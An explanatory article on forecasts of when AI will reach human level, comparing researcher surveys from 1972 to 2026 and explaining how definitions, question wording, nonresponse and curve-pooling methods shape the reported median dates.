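# When AI will reach human level: researchers' median forecasts and the reasoning behind them

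## What is being forecast, and what a median date means

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, usually at or above the human level. Researchers have made such forecasts for more than half a century. Some come from surveys that pool brief answers from hundreds or thousands of AI researchers. Others come from one person or a small team reasoning from technical facts about how AI works and what drives its progress. A full forecast gives a probability for each future year, but most public discussion reduces it to the median date, the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened.

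The published medians lie far apart, sometimes within one survey. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed researchers who have published AI papers since 2016. It collected its latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives the pooled median dates as 2042 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2098 for the automation of every occupation. The 56-year gap is odd, because occupations consist of tasks. The AI Futures Project, a small group that builds mathematical models of AI progress, forecasts the "automated coder", an AI that a leading AI company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) gave personal medians for it of January 2030, November 2027 and January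 2029.

Some of the gap between forecasts reflects real disagreement about AI. Much of it comes from how the questions are worded and from the information lost when a forecast is reduced to a single year.

### Four milestones

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2023 round of the AI Impacts survey, whose two main questions were about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL). HLMI arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". FAOL arrives when, for any occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. In both cases respondents had to consider feasibility, not adoption, and leave out anything where being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury.

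Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition beyond a rough sense of AI at or above human level across most cognitive work, so a forecast date for AGI means little without the forecaster's definition. The Forecasting Research Institute studies forecasting methods and runs a standing panel of experts. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial AI system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in it, at no more than five times the cost of the human. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, has a four-part definition that includes general robotic skills. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours argues in *Shrinking AGI timelines* that this definition is both too strict and too loose. The robotics requirement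 pushes the date back because robotics lags behind other abilities, yet a system could meet all four conditions and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

In 2016, Holden Karnofsky of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy defined transformative AI as AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. This definition doesn't depend on a comparison with human skill.

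Suppose AI does all desk work long before any robot can wire a house. House wiring was among the tasks with the latest forecast dates in the 2023 survey. Here is one such future, with invented years.

| Year | What happens | Milestone |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | An AI company would sooner lose all its software engineers than its coding AI | Automated coder |
| 2032 | AI beats top professionals at every desk job, at up to five times their cost | AGI, as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it |
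| 2037 | AI-run research and administration have changed the economy as much as steam and factories once did | Transformative AI |
| 2050 | A robot can wire a house better and more cheaply than an electrician, and no other task remains | HLMI, and by the letter FAOL |
| 2070 | The last human electrician retires | None (this is adoption) |

Someone who foresaw this whole sequence perfectly could correctly answer "when will AI reach human level?" with either 2032 or 2050, depending on the definition of human level. A Metaculus forecaster would probably give a date between the two, based on how good the robots had to be.

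High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) share a row because a machine that does every task in an electrician's job better than the electrician can also do the whole job better. Grace and colleagues make much the same point, and say they do not know why respondents date the two so differently. Perhaps people who read "task" picture one wiring job on a clean test site, while people who read "occupation" picture everything an electrician does over a career, including working on crumbling walls and dealing with customers.

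### What the median leaves out

$F(t)$ is the probability that a milestone has arrived by year $t$. It never falls, because anything that has happened by 2040 has also happened by 2041. The forecast's 10th percentile, median and 90th percentile are the years in which $F$ reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents for these three years.

The median pins down one point and leaves the slope open. Take two forecasters who both have a median of 2050. The first has a bell-shaped forecast centred on that year, with a standard deviation of five years, and so gives a chance of about 0.1% that the milestone arrives before 2035. The second has no idea about timing and simply thinks that, in any year before the milestone arrives, the chance of its arriving within the next twelve months is the same. Counting from 2026, that forecaster's curve is

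$$F(t) = 1 - 0.5^{(t-2026)/24}$$

which comes to 23% by 2035. The 10% point falls around 2030 and the 90% point around 2106. The two would look identical in a headline.

Actual forecasts resemble the second curve more than the first. People cite the 2023 survey for "human-level AI in the 2040s", and its pooled answers gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047, but also a 10% chance by 2027. 80,000 Hours places the survey's 25% point in the early 2030s, within about a decade of the survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave AGI a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

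Many of these curves are also lopsided, because the forecast event can't happen before today but could happen arbitrarily late. Eli Lifland's August forecast for the automated coder gives a 10% chance of arrival by June 2027, 50% by January 2030 and 90% by October 2070. The median alone doesn't show the remaining 10% chance that it takes over forty years longer.

### Doubt within one head, and disagreement between heads

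A pooled forecast can be wide because each forecaster is uncertain or because the forecasters disagree. Suppose that in one group of ten, everyone thinks the milestone is equally likely to come in 2040 or 2100, and in another group of ten, five are certain of 2040 and five are certain of 2100. Averaging the forecasts within each group gives the same result. But half of the second group is right, and it would be very useful to find out which half, whereas everyone in the first group is equally unsure.

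In the AI Futures forecasts, the three authors' medians are within 26 months of each other, but their 90% points span 40 years: April 2030 for Daniel Kokotajlo, January 2050 for Brendan Halstead and October 2070 for Lifland. The three are close colleagues working with the same model. Nearly all of their disagreement is about how long AI could take if progress is slow, which can't be seen from their medians.

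The disagreement is easier to see in larger groups. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cites a 2025 Forecasting Research Institute panel on whether AI will, by 2040, solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous mathematical problems. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%.

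The shaded band around a pooled curve often shows how precisely the average is known, rather than how widely individual forecasts vary. Grace and colleagues drew a 95% confidence interval around their curve, and it was narrower in 2023 than in 2022. They warn that it narrowed because the survey had nearly four times as many respondents, and that individual forecasts had not converged. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* redraws the results with the middle half of the individual curves shaded, to show the range of opinion.

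### Forecasts with conditions attached

Many timelines hold only if something else holds. Before the HLMI questions, the surveyors told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Answers under that assumption exclude a great war or a collapse of research funding, and anyone who wants an all-things-considered forecast has to put those back. With $A$ for arrival by some year and $C$ for the condition,

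$$P(A) = P(A \mid C)\,P(C) + P(A \mid \text{not } C)\,P(\text{not } C)$$

A respondent might give human-level AI a 50% chance by 2042 if science continues without major disruption, but only 10% if there is one. If they think a major disruption has a 15% chance, their unconditional probability for 2042 is 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15, or 44%, and their median date is a few years later.

The FAOL questions included no such instruction, but that can't explain much of why the automation of occupations looks so remote. 80,000 Hours reports that respondents in the 2023 round gave FAOL a 20% chance by 2079. The conditional chance of HLMI was above 50% by then, since it had reached 50% in 2047. If FAOL and HLMI are the same event and only the condition separates the answers, $P(C)$ can be no higher than 0.2/0.5, or 40%. Respondents would have to put the chance of a major disruption to science at 60% or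 more, and few people think it is that high.

The 2050 median from the Forecasting Research Institute has a condition of its own, and a fairly important one. The Institute first asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of its panel will agree that AGI exists. It then asked for the year, supposing that this happens. The median expert answered 80% to the first question and 2050 to the second. Multiply the two and the chance by 2050 comes to about 40%. The overall 50% point lies where the conditional curve reaches 62.5%, which a straight line between 2050 and 2065 would place around 2057 or 2058. (This is rough, because the median expert on one question need not be the median expert on the other.)

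Modellers also attach conditions to their forecasts. Lifland and colleagues make their August dates conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. A superhuman AI researcher is an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers. In the same post they call for an industry-wide pause. If companies paused and 2027 passed without the milestone, that would not show whether the forecast was right.

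### The inside view and the outside view

The usual vocabulary for how a forecaster arrives at the curve comes from the psychology of judgment. In *Intuitive Prediction* (1979), Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky separated evidence about the particular case from evidence about how similar cases turned out, and argued that people rely on the first and neglect the second. They called one result the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take even when one knows that similar projects ran late. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), Kahneman and Dan Lovallo called forecasting from the first kind of evidence the inside view and forecasting from the second the outside view.

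Their main example comes from Kahneman's own experience. In the 1970s he was on a team in Israel writing a school curriculum on judgment and decision making. He asked everyone to write down how many months the team would need to finish a draft, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30. Then he asked the team's curriculum expert to think of comparable teams at the same stage. The expert recalled that about 40% of them had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He rated this team slightly below average. Yet a few minutes earlier he had written down an optimistic number like everyone else, without connecting it to what he knew about other teams. The team finished eight years later.

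Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 remedy combines the two views. Start from the average of the similar cases, then move toward the case-specific estimate only as far as such estimates have proved reliable:

$$\text{forecast} = \text{class average} + r \times (\text{own estimate} - \text{class average})$$

Here $r$ runs from 0, when case-specific estimates predict nothing, to 1, when they predict perfectly. If we take the curriculum team's class average as 8.5 years among teams that finished, its inside estimate as 2 years, and guess that $r$ is 0.2, the forecast is 7.2 years. This doesn't account for the 40% of teams that never finished.

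With AI, the inside view means reasoning from things like computing power, measured abilities and the speed of research. It is the only way to use news about the case itself, and a reader can inspect its assumptions and argue with them. Its weakness, as the curriculum team found, is that it leaves out obstacles nobody has thought of. Its dates can also swing a lot as the inputs change. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), and by August it was November 2027. It is hard to tell from the dates alone whether this was a proper response to fast progress or a sign that the method was never very stable.

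The outside view accounts for obstacles the forecaster didn't list, because the records of past projects include the delays such obstacles caused. But it needs a set of similar cases. Those exist for school curricula, but no one has yet built human-level AI, so the forecaster must choose a stand-in, such as earlier technologies, earlier predictions about AI, or long-standing research goals in other sciences. These give different dates, and choosing among them requires the kind of knowledge about the case that the outside view was supposed to set aside. The outside view also does badly when a case differs sharply from its predecessors, as people with the shortest timelines believe AI does.

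Most published timelines mix the two views, and the forecasters may not say in what proportions. A survey respondent who simply answers "2045" gives no indication of the proportions.

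## What surveys of researchers have found since 1972

The oldest known poll on human-level AI dates from 1972. Donald Michie, who worked on machine intelligence at the University of Edinburgh, asked 67 British and American computer scientists how long it would be before computers showed the intelligence of a human adult. They could answer 5, 10, 20, 50 or more than 50 years. The median answer, which Michie published in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973), was 50 years, or 2022. That date is imprecise because there was no option between 20 and 50 years. A respondent who expected human-level AI in 2008, for example, would have had to choose between 1992 and the slightly nearer 2022. Even so, most of these scientists were more cautious than the early field's reputation for extreme optimism suggests.

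No one seems to have repeated the 1972 survey for more than thirty years. When surveys resumed, organizers first polled conference audiences, then wrote to thousands of authors of AI papers, and more recently recruited standing panels. The forecast dates differ partly because these methods reach different people.

### Polls at conferences

In 2009 Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 people at a conference on AGI, one of a series that Ben Goertzel helped to found. They asked when an AI would pass the Turing test, in which a machine must convince people in conversation that it is human. The median answer, reported in *How Long Until Human-Level AI?* (2011), was 2040. In January 2011 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute polled 35 people at their institute's conference on machine intelligence. Their *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011) gives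 a median of 2050 for human-level machine intelligence, and 2150 for a 90% chance of it.

Everyone in these two samples had chosen to spend several days discussing human-level AI. A researcher who thought it was centuries away would probably not have done so.

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013 about when a machine would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Overall, respondents gave an even chance of this around 2040 to 2050 and a nine in ten chance by 2075. The median year for an even chance was 2040 among people from an AGI conference, 2048 among people from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, and 2050 among both members of the Greek AI association and the hundred most-cited AI authors.

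The AGI group also had by far the highest response rate, at about 65%, compared with 29% for the most-cited authors and 10% for the Greek association. So the group with the earliest dates supplied 72 of the 170 answers, or 42%, and the pooled median was 2040, the same as the AGI group's own. The selection bias is clear but not huge. The AGI group's dates were eight to ten years earlier than everyone else's, and changing the wording of a question can shift a date by much more than that.

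### Surveys of published authors

In 2016, AI Impacts wrote to every author with a paper at the previous year's NeurIPS or ICML, the two main machine-learning conferences. This group included people who work on image recognition or optimisation theory and may never have thought about human-level AI. Of the 1,634 people contacted, 352 replied, and they gave HLMI an even chance by 2061. For FAOL, the automation of all occupations, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) lists the median individual answers as 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for a 50% chance and 200 years for a 90% chance. These numbers are so round that it's hard to believe many respondents had worked them out.

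Early in 2017 Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, used Müller and Bostrom's definition to survey 200 authors from AI conferences, 101 robotics specialists and 548 readers of The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion About Technological Unemployment* (2018) reports median dates of 2061 for the AI authors and 2065 for the roboticists, both more than twenty years later than the readers' median of 2039.

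Ross Gruetzemacher, David Paradice and Kang Bok Lee collected forecasts in the summer of 2018 at two large general AI conferences and a third about human-level AI. *Forecasting Extreme Labor Displacement* (2020) gives an even chance that AI could automate 90% of current human tasks within 25 years, and 99% within 50. Attendees of the conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates, with less uncertainty, than the other attendees.

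Baobao Zhang, Noemi Dreksler and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML in late 2019. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that the 296 answers gave an even chance of human-level AI by 2060. The team also resurveyed some of the people who had answered the 2016 AI Impacts survey. This group's pooled date had moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was small enough that the shift could be due to chance. Every other trend in this literature compares different groups of people, so this is the only result that shows how the same researchers' views on human-level AI changed over several years.

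| Survey | Year fielded | Who answered | Answers | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michie | 1972 | British and American computer scientists | 67 | Computers with adult human intelligence | 2022 |
| Baum and colleagues | 2009 | Attendees of an AGI conference | 21 | Passing the Turing test | 2040 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | 2011 | Attendees of a machine-intelligence conference | 35 | Human-level machine intelligence | 2050 |
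| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | Two conferences, a national association, most-cited authors | 170 | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 (2040 to 2050 by group) |
| AI Impacts (Grace and colleagues) | 2016 | NeurIPS and ICML authors | 352 | HLMI | 2061 |
| Walsh | 2017 | AI authors and robotics specialists | 301 | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2061 (AI), 2065 (robotics) |
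| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | 2018 | Attendees of three AI conferences | 165 | 99% of current human tasks | 2068 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | NeurIPS and ICML authors | 296 | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median paid worker | 2060 |
| AI Impacts | 2022 | NeurIPS and ICML authors | 738 | HLMI | 2060 |
| AI Impacts | 2023 | Authors at six AI venues | 2,778 | HLMI | 2047 |
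| AI Impacts | 2024 | Authors at six AI venues | 1,580 | HLMI | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute (LEAP) | April–May 2026 | Standing panel of experts and superforecasters | 339 experts on the panel at its 2025 launch | AGI in non-physical occupations, if most of the panel agrees before 2100 that it exists | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |

Five surveys of working researchers between 2016 and 2022, run by four teams using four definitions of human-level AI, put the median forecast between 2060 and 2068. The median then fell by thirteen years in a single survey round.

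### The AI Impacts series

Only AI Impacts has asked nearly the same questions often enough to show a trend.

| Round | Response rate | HLMI | Years ahead | FAOL | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 21% | 2061 | 45 | 2136 | 120 |
| 2022 | 17% | 2060 | 38 | 2164 | 142 |
| 2023 | 15% | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 93 |
| 2024 | 10% | 2042 | 18 | 2098 | 74 |

(AI Impacts first reported the 2022 date for HLMI as 2059, and Portfolio still uses that figure. The two are the same result.)

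Between 2016 and 2024, the expected wait for HLMI fell by 27 years, from 45 to 18. Eight of those years reflect the passage of time, and the other 19 reflect a change of opinion in the field. Thirteen of the 19 came between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and then GPT-4. AI Impacts reports that the expected time to human-level performance fell by one to five decades over that period, depending on the question.

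Part of that drop could be due to a change in the sample. The 2022 round covered two venues, and the 2023 round covered six: NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and the journal JMLR. AAAI and IJCAI publish a lot of AI research outside machine learning. But the 2024 round used the same six venues as 2023, and the date still moved five years earlier, so the new venues can't explain all of the change since 2022.

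The 2023 round had 2,778 respondents, but *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports that the HLMI date is based on 1,714 answers. The surveyors randomly assigned each person to either HLMI or FAOL, so the two dates come from different groups of respondents.

Between 2016 and 2022 the HLMI date moved by one year, while the FAOL date moved 28 years later. The FAOL date is probably unstable, because it lies so far out that a modest number of people answering "500 years" can shift it substantially. This seems likelier than researchers becoming that much more pessimistic about automating jobs, but not tasks, during the years that produced the first large language models. The FAOL date also depends on the method used to calculate it. In 2016 the median individual answer was 100 years, which would be 2116, while the pooled curve gave 2136. Since 2022 the HLMI and FAOL dates have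 moved in the same direction, and the gap between them has narrowed from 104 years to 56.

Both questions were about feasibility, not adoption, so one popular explanation for the gap is wrong. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which would be a reason to expect FAOL later. Some respondents may still have thought about deployment when they answered.

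AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at one of the six venues in 2023 to take part in the 2024 round. It received 2,052 replies and removed those from people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. It published the results as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. AI Impacts calls the survey the largest of AI researchers at the time, but that can't be right, because the previous round had 2,778 respondents.

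The larger problem is that the researchers answered in December 2024, but their answers weren't published until 21 months later. Until then, 2047 was the newest figure anyone could cite, and the April 2026 review of AGI forecasting cites it. The new figure, 2042, reflects what researchers thought before they had seen any of the developments in AI in 2025 and 2026. If their forecasts have kept shifting at the previous year's rate, the median is now earlier than 2042, but no one has surveyed these researchers since.

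### Panels of experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute selects participants in advance, rather than relying on whoever replies to a mass mailing, and in some projects has them argue with each other. Its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts). Teams exchanged arguments over several months and tried to change each other's minds. The experts' median forecast for AGI was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060.

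Its newer panel, LEAP (the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel), launched in 2025 with 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and a sample of the public. Economists and policy specialists made up more than half of the experts, who also included 76 computer scientists and 76 people from the AI industry.

The experts on this panel, who answered in April and May 2026, gave a median of 2050 for AGI. The superforecasters' median was 2047. Both medians are conditional on most panelists agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists.

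Superforecasters now expect AGI thirteen years earlier than they did in 2022, and slightly before the experts do. The experts' forecast appears to have moved four years later, which would be strange given AI's progress in between. It is more likely that different experts were answering a different question. The tournament recruited partly from organisations that work on existential risk, where short timelines are common, while LEAP's experts include many economists.

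The superforecasters' median forecast is also the earliest on a more concrete question. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. Portfolio notes that across LEAP's questions, the public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of forecasts. In Walsh's survey nine years earlier, the laypeople expected human-level AI sooner than the experts did. Walsh's laypeople had volunteered after reading about AI online, though, so public opinion may have changed less than the comparison suggests.

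LEAP's date for AGI is eight years further away than the 2024 AI Impacts round's date for HLMI, and even further without the condition attached. This is hard to explain, because LEAP's AGI needs no physical skills and is allowed to cost more than a human, so it is an easier milestone and should come first. The LEAP panel also answered sixteen months later, after more progress. Some of the difference must come from who was asked, and some from the test for arrival. LEAP counts AGI as having arrived when a majority of the panel agrees that it has, and experts can argue for a long time about whether a system qualifies.

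In an online poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews in October 2026, 22.3% said that AGI already exists. However, Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a small sample that included authors of unreviewed preprints, and a definition of AGI much looser than LEAP's.

*Introducing LEAP* reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance to "rapid" progress by 2030 and a 28% chance to slow progress. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. A commenter objected that panelists had estimated what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, rather than the probability of each scenario. Someone certain that progress will be moderate might still expect 23% of their colleagues to call it rapid. The AGI question does ask for a probability, so this objection doesn't apply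 to it.

### Who answers and who is missing

Nine out of ten researchers invited to the 2024 round didn't reply. How much that matters depends on how they differ from the tenth who did. If $r$ is the response rate, $\bar y_R$ the average date among people who replied and $\bar y_N$ the average among people who didn't, then the error in the reported average is

$$\bar y_R - \bar y_{\text{all}} = (1-r)\,(\bar y_R - \bar y_N)$$

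Suppose non-respondents would have given dates ten years later on average than respondents did. The reported average would then be nine years too early at a 10% response rate, and 7.9 years too early at the 2016 rate of 21%. The survey's pooled median isn't a plain average, but non-response biases it in much the same way. The fall in response rates since 2016 therefore makes little difference by itself. The bias depends mainly on how much respondents' and non-respondents' forecasts differ, which no one can observe directly.

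AI Impacts has tried to keep nonresponse bias small. In 2023 it paid respondents and revealed little about the survey's subject in the invitation, so that people with strong views about AI risk would have no special reason to open it. Grace and colleagues then compared response rates between groups of researchers and found that most were similar. This check is useful but limited, because a surveyor can look up a researcher's publications or country, but not whether someone who never replied thinks AGI is coming in 2030. A commenter on the 2023 results objected that a 15% response rate leaves plenty of room for bias. In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts defends the rate as respectable for this kind of survey and points to another survey of researchers that had a 4% response rate. That is a fair defence of the surveyors, but the views of the other 85% remain unknown.

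Respondents' other answers give some indirect evidence about whether the replies came mainly from people gripped by the idea of superhuman AI. In 2016 the survey asked about the intelligence explosion, the argument that AI able to do AI research would improve itself at runaway speed. Half of respondents in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* thought the argument unlikely to be broadly correct, and 29% thought it likely. In 2024, Portfolio reports, 34% said they would be most optimistic if AI developed faster over the next five years, 34% if it developed more slowly and 29% at the current pace. These answers suggest that the sample was not made up mainly of activists on either side. It could still have included too many people with strong views on both sides and too few who don't care, since people who don't care are the least likely to fill in a survey.

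The comparison between 2023 and 2024 is less reassuring. The response rate fell from 15% to 10%, while the share who wanted much slower progress rose from 5% to 9%, the median probability of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 5% to 10%, and the HLMI date moved five years earlier. Researchers may well have become more worried and more impressed, but the same changes would appear if the less interested third of the earlier respondents had stopped replying.

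The people closest to the most capable systems are probably under-represented. AI Impacts finds its respondents through papers at venues where the leading AI companies have published less and less, and its own researchers think this left company staff under-weighted in the 2024 sample. Including more of them would most likely make the median forecast earlier, since the median LEAP expert expects far less progress than the heads of the leading laboratories do. It is less clear that the forecast would be more accurate. Company staff have the advantage of seeing unreleased models, but they also took jobs at companies that say they are building AGI, where people who think the project is hopeless mostly don't apply, and some of them own shares.

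No proper survey exists of current and former staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The nearest thing in 2026 is a set of filmed interviews with them by the non-profit Palisade Research. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade admits the interviews aren't representative. Palisade recruited through its own contacts, safety teams are over-represented, and 12 of the 22 interviews had been released when the article was written. The interviews also focus more on the dangers of AI than on when it will reach human level.

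The largest known gap in forecasts is between researchers who studied in Asia and those who studied in North America. In the 2016 survey, respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years (2046), and those who took it in North America expected it in 74 (2090), even though both groups publish at the same conferences and read the same papers. Citation counts and seniority made no clear difference. The headline forecast of 2061 combined these two quite different opinions, which few of the news stories about it mentioned.

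The regional gap also means that the headline forecast depends on how many respondents come from each region. By a rough calculation, moving ten percentage points of the sample from the North American group to the Asian one would bring the average forward by about four years without anyone changing their mind. Researchers from China have become a larger part of the field since 2016, which may explain some of the drift toward earlier dates. But it can't explain the thirteen-year drop between two rounds only fourteen months apart. If the regional gap stayed the same size, a drop that large would require a shift of about 30 percentage points in the sample.

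## How survey answers become one median year

The surveyors calculated the 2047 date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in the 2023 AI Impacts survey from 1,714 sets of answers. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The surveyors had to choose how to word the question, how to draw a curve through each set of three points and how to combine the curves into one. The wording affects the result a great deal, the type of curve hardly affects it, and the combining rule mostly changes the early and late ends of the forecast.

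### From three answers to a curve

Suppose a respondent gives HLMI a 10% chance within 5 years, a 50% chance within 20 and a 90% chance within 50. In 2023 these were the median answers from people who had to name years, so the example is fairly typical. To get a probability for every other year, Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve that starts at zero and has a long tail to the right. Its density is

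$$f(t)=\frac{t^{k-1}e^{-t/\theta}}{\Gamma(k)\,\theta^{k}}$$

where $t$ is the number of years after the survey, $k$ sets the shape and $\theta$ stretches the curve in time. ($\Gamma(k)$ only makes the total probability come to 1.) With $k=1$ the yearly chance of arrival is constant. The surveyors look for the $k$ and $\theta$ that bring the fitted probabilities $F(t_i)$ as close as possible to the stated ones $p_i$, by minimising

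$$\sum_{i=1}^{3}\bigl(p_i-F(t_i)\bigr)^2$$

A shape of 1.5 and a scale of 17 years fit this respondent's answers well. The fitted curve gives 10% at 5 years, 50% at 20 and 88% at 50.

A curve with two adjustable numbers can match any two points but usually not three, so some people's answers fit less well. In a December 2024 reanalysis of the 2023 answers, published with AI Impacts, Tom Adamczewski found extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the data. One respondent had given a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which reduced the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to one in 5,000. This can happen because the fitting rule counts a jump from 90% to 99.98% as no worse than one from 50% to 60%.

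Adamczewski tried a different rule, log loss, which picks the curve that minimises

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{3}\bigl[p_i\log F(t_i)+(1-p_i)\log(1-F(t_i))\bigr]$$

and so penalises errors near 0% and 100% much more heavily. He also tried a family of curves of his own that pass through all three points exactly. (The mathematics behind them is proprietary, but he released the fitted curves.) Neither change made much difference to the pooled result.

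The type of curve can make a large difference to one person's forecast. People who were asked how likely full automation of labor (FAOL) was within set numbers of years gave median answers of 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50. Those answers don't include a 50% date, so it has to be read from a curve fitted to them. A gamma curve with a shape of 2 and a scale of 94 years matches the answers to within about half a percentage point and puts the 50% date 158 years away. A lognormal curve, another common lopsided shape, matches them just as well but puts that date 229 years away, which is 71 years later.

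The pooled date avoids most of this problem because the surveyors average the probabilities for each year, not the dates. The pooled median for full automation of labor (FAOL) is 2116. For that year, the gamma curve gives a probability of 26% and the lognormal gives 22%, so swapping one for the other barely changes the average.

### Averaging the curves

With $n$ respondents, the pooled curve is

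$$\bar F(t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_i(t)$$

and the headline date is the year in which it reaches 50%. This is only one way to combine forecasts, and a group of three is enough to show how much can depend on it.

Ana, Ben and Carla each think that the chance of the milestone arriving in any given year is constant. Ana's median is 5 years away, Ben's is 40 and Carla's is 200. The mean of their curves reaches 50% when

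$$2^{-t/5}+2^{-t/40}+2^{-t/200}=1.5$$

which happens after about 31 years. The median of their medians is 40 years, and the mean of their medians is about 82.

The 31-year figure is for someone who thinks each of the three is equally likely to be right and wants to know when the milestone becomes more likely than not. It is earlier than Ben's median because by year 31 Ana is almost certain that the milestone has arrived, and her curve alone brings the average to 33%. Carla still gives it a 10% chance by then, but if she gave it none, the average would fall by only about three percentage points. The 40-year figure is the median of the middle person in the group. The 82-year figure is the average of the three medians, and it depends mostly on Carla's. If her median were 2,000 years instead of 200, the mean of the medians would jump to 682 years, while the mean of the curves would reach 50%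 after 39 years and the median of the medians would stay at 40.

Asked how many years it would take for full automation of labor (FAOL) to become 50% likely, the 2023 respondents gave a median answer of 70 years and a mean of about 784,000, because a few people had typed enormous numbers. This is why survey reports don't give the mean of the dates.

The two usable rules differ more at the ends than in the middle:

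| Rule | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the three curves | 2 years | 31 years | 350 years |
| Median of the three curves | 6 years | 40 years | 133 years |

Adamczewski found the same pattern for each milestone he plotted. The mean curve starts rising earlier and finishes later because it includes the disagreement between people as well as each person's own doubt. Ignoring the disagreement would discard much of the variation in forecasts. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that disagreement between experts and each expert's own doubt each accounted for roughly half of the variation in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, LEAP.

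One weakness of the mean of the curves is that it barely reflects how close an extreme answer is to 0% or 100%. If two people give 1% and 10%, their mean is 5.5%. If the lower answer drops to 0.1%, the mean only falls to about 5%, although that person now thinks the event is ten times less likely. Some forecasting researchers prefer to convert the probabilities to odds and take the geometric mean, which in this example falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. Adamczewski couldn't use that method on the survey because many respondents answered exactly 0% or 100%, and a single 0% makes the pooled probability zero.

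Adamczewski could use his alternative method once he had replaced every answer below 10% with 10% and every answer above 90% with 90%. The results then roughly matched the ordinary mean, so the published method comes close to ignoring how far answers go beyond those limits. Adamczewski thinks this ignores too much, since the survey itself asks people for their 10% and 90% dates. But some of the 0% answers are surely overconfident, and taking them at face value would be worse.

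### Years for given probabilities, or probabilities for given years

Half of the respondents named the years by which they thought HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving, which AI Impacts calls the fixed-probabilities framing. The other half gave the probability that it would arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years, which is the fixed-years framing. The first group gave HLMI an even chance within 17 years, or by 2040, and the second within 34 years, or by 2057. The published estimate of 2047 combines the two.

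The surveyors assigned the wordings at random, so the gap can't come from optimists choosing one version. It also appears in the raw answers, so the curve fitting didn't create it. Respondents asked for the number of years until a 50% chance gave a median of 20, while those asked for the probability at 40 years gave a median of 50%.

Grace and colleagues report the effect in all three rounds from 2016 to 2023 but don't explain it. Each wording may suggest part of the answer. Respondents asked for the year when HLMI will be 90% likely have to accept that such a year exists and name one, while those asked how likely HLMI is within ten years can comfortably write a small number or zero.

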